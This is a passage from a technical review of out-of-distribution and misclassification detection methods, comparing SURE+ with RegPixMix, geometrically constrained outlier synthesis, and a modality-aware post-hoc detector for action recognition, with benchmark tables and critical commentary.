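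Li and colleagues removed SURE's cosine classifier and correctness ranking loss, and replaced its two optimisation techniques with similar ones. They then added RegPixMix, which repeatedly mixes a training image with a texture image or a distorted copy of itself. RegPixMix helped most with unknown classes. With MSP, it lowered DS-AURC from 181.9 to 173.5 on near images and from 368.0 to 314.0 on far ones.

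RegPixMix keeps the full label, so an image of a cat mixed with a texture is still labelled 100% "cat". The mixed image is therefore not a synthetic failure in the sense of OpenMix, and the network does not learn to lower its confidence on it.

Whether training or a second score helps more depends on the network. These are DS-AURC values for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and for ImageNet with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer:

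| Network and scores | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 202.4 | 367.6 | 168.3 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary, MSP and ReAct | 199.6 | 331.4 | 146.4 | 39.3 |
| SURE+, MSP | 173.5 | 314.0 | 156.0 | 38.1 |
| SURE+, MSP and ReAct | 169.0 | 284.4 | 144.7 | 31.6 |

On CIFAR-100, SURE+ with MSP alone easily beat the ordinary network with two scores. On ImageNet, adding ReAct to the ordinary network helped more than SURE+ training did on near images, and almost as much on far ones, so someone with a strong pretrained model could get much of the benefit without SURE+ training. PixMix, a simpler training method, also beat SURE+ on near ImageNet images, reaching 139.8 with a different second score.

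Li and colleagues did not test outlier exposure or OpenMix, and list them as future work. In principle, two thresholds would suit outlier exposure well. A network trained with outlier exposure could supply the OOD score, while an ordinary network supplied the prediction and its confidence. The harm that outlier exposure does to error detection would then no longer matter, but this would require running two networks.

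### Where synthetic outliers should lie

OpenMix worked best with blends at a moderate distance from the training images, and MFS lost its benefit when the swaps were too small. Neither method measures that distance. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, set it directly, for detecting unknown classes:

1. Collect the embeddings of each class and find the directions in which they vary least.
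2. Start at the class average and move along one of these directions, or along their average.
3. Measure how unusual the new point is by its squared Mahalanobis distance, and compare it with held-out training images.
4. Find the two positions at which the point is as unusual as the 95th and 99th percentiles of those images.
5. Pick a random position between the two as the synthetic outlier.
6. Train the network to separate the energies of ordinary embeddings and outliers by a margin.

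Along a direction with variance 0.01, a point at distance α from the average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of α²/0.01. If the two percentiles are 9 and 16, the outliers lie between 0.3 and 0.4 from the average. A short move along a direction in which the class hardly varies is enough to produce a point unlike any real image of that class.

Karzanov and Detyniecki want outliers that are distinguishable from ordinary images, but not trivially so, and they report better detection than earlier methods of unknown classes that resemble the known ones. But the percentiles control only the total distance. If embeddings had 100 independent Gaussian features, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the squared distance would be about 124 and 136. An ordinary embedding reaches such a total through many small deviations, while an outlier that moves along a single direction needs one deviation of more than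 11 standard deviations, which a network could easily learn to recognise.

The method also isn't designed to generate outliers in the regions of other known classes, where misclassified images tend to lie. Its success on unknown classes is therefore no evidence that the same outliers would help a network detect its own errors.

### A post-hoc detector that compares modalities

ACR trains a network to respond to conflict between modalities. In *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) look for a related signal after training. They found that on familiar clips, a weighted sum of the video and flow classifiers' logits predicts the fused classifier's output almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.998 on HMDB51. The prediction is less accurate on unknown actions.

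Their detector fits this weighted sum for each class on held-out familiar clips. For a new clip, it converts the predicted fused logits to probabilities and measures their distance from the fused classifier's actual probabilities. If the weighted sum predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the fused classifier gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the distance is 0.39. A second score measures how far the joined embedding deviates in directions where training clips barely vary, much as CANARY does.

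The detector rescales both scores to the range of ordinary logits, giving s′ and r′, and computes

(exp(s′) + exp(r′)) / (Σ exp(zᵢ) + exp(s′) + exp(r′))

where the zᵢ are the fused logits. This is a softmax with two extra outputs for "unknown", so it works like a reject class that needs no synthetic failures and no retraining.

Doorenbos and colleagues compare it with networks trained on synthetic outliers. The table shows averages over four unknown datasets, with Kinetics-600 as the known dataset. DPU builds on A2D and adjusts the centre of each class during training. For A2D and DPU, the table uses whichever type of score gave the lowest FPR95.

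| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Mixing | 54.8 | 79.2 | 73.7 |
| A2D with NP-Mix | 50.2 | 82.7 | 73.7 |
| DPU | 45.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 |
| Modality-aware detector | 39.7 | 89.1 | 75.2 |

The detector's 15-point lead over Feature Mixing overstates what it adds. Its accuracy equals DPU's, which suggests that it ran on DPU-trained networks, so its 6-point gain over DPU is the fairer comparison. A2D with NP-Mix had a lower FPR95 than the detector on HAC (42.0 against 44.2), and DPU outperformed it on EPIC-Kitchens.

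The Feature Mixing result also uses only the energy score. For A2D with NP-Mix, replacing energy with a better post-hoc score lowered FPR95 by 5.1 points, from 55.3 to 50.2, while NP-Mix and Feature Mixing differ by only 0.6 points. On this benchmark, the choice of post-hoc score matters more than the choice between these two ways of making outliers.

ACR already trains the classifier that the detector needs for each modality. Running the detector on an ACR network would show whether the two methods pick up the same conflicts. If the detector added little, that would mean ACR had already taught the fused classifier to lower its confidence when the modalities disagree. The same test could include misclassified clips from known classes, where a broken link between the modalities may be a much weaker signal.
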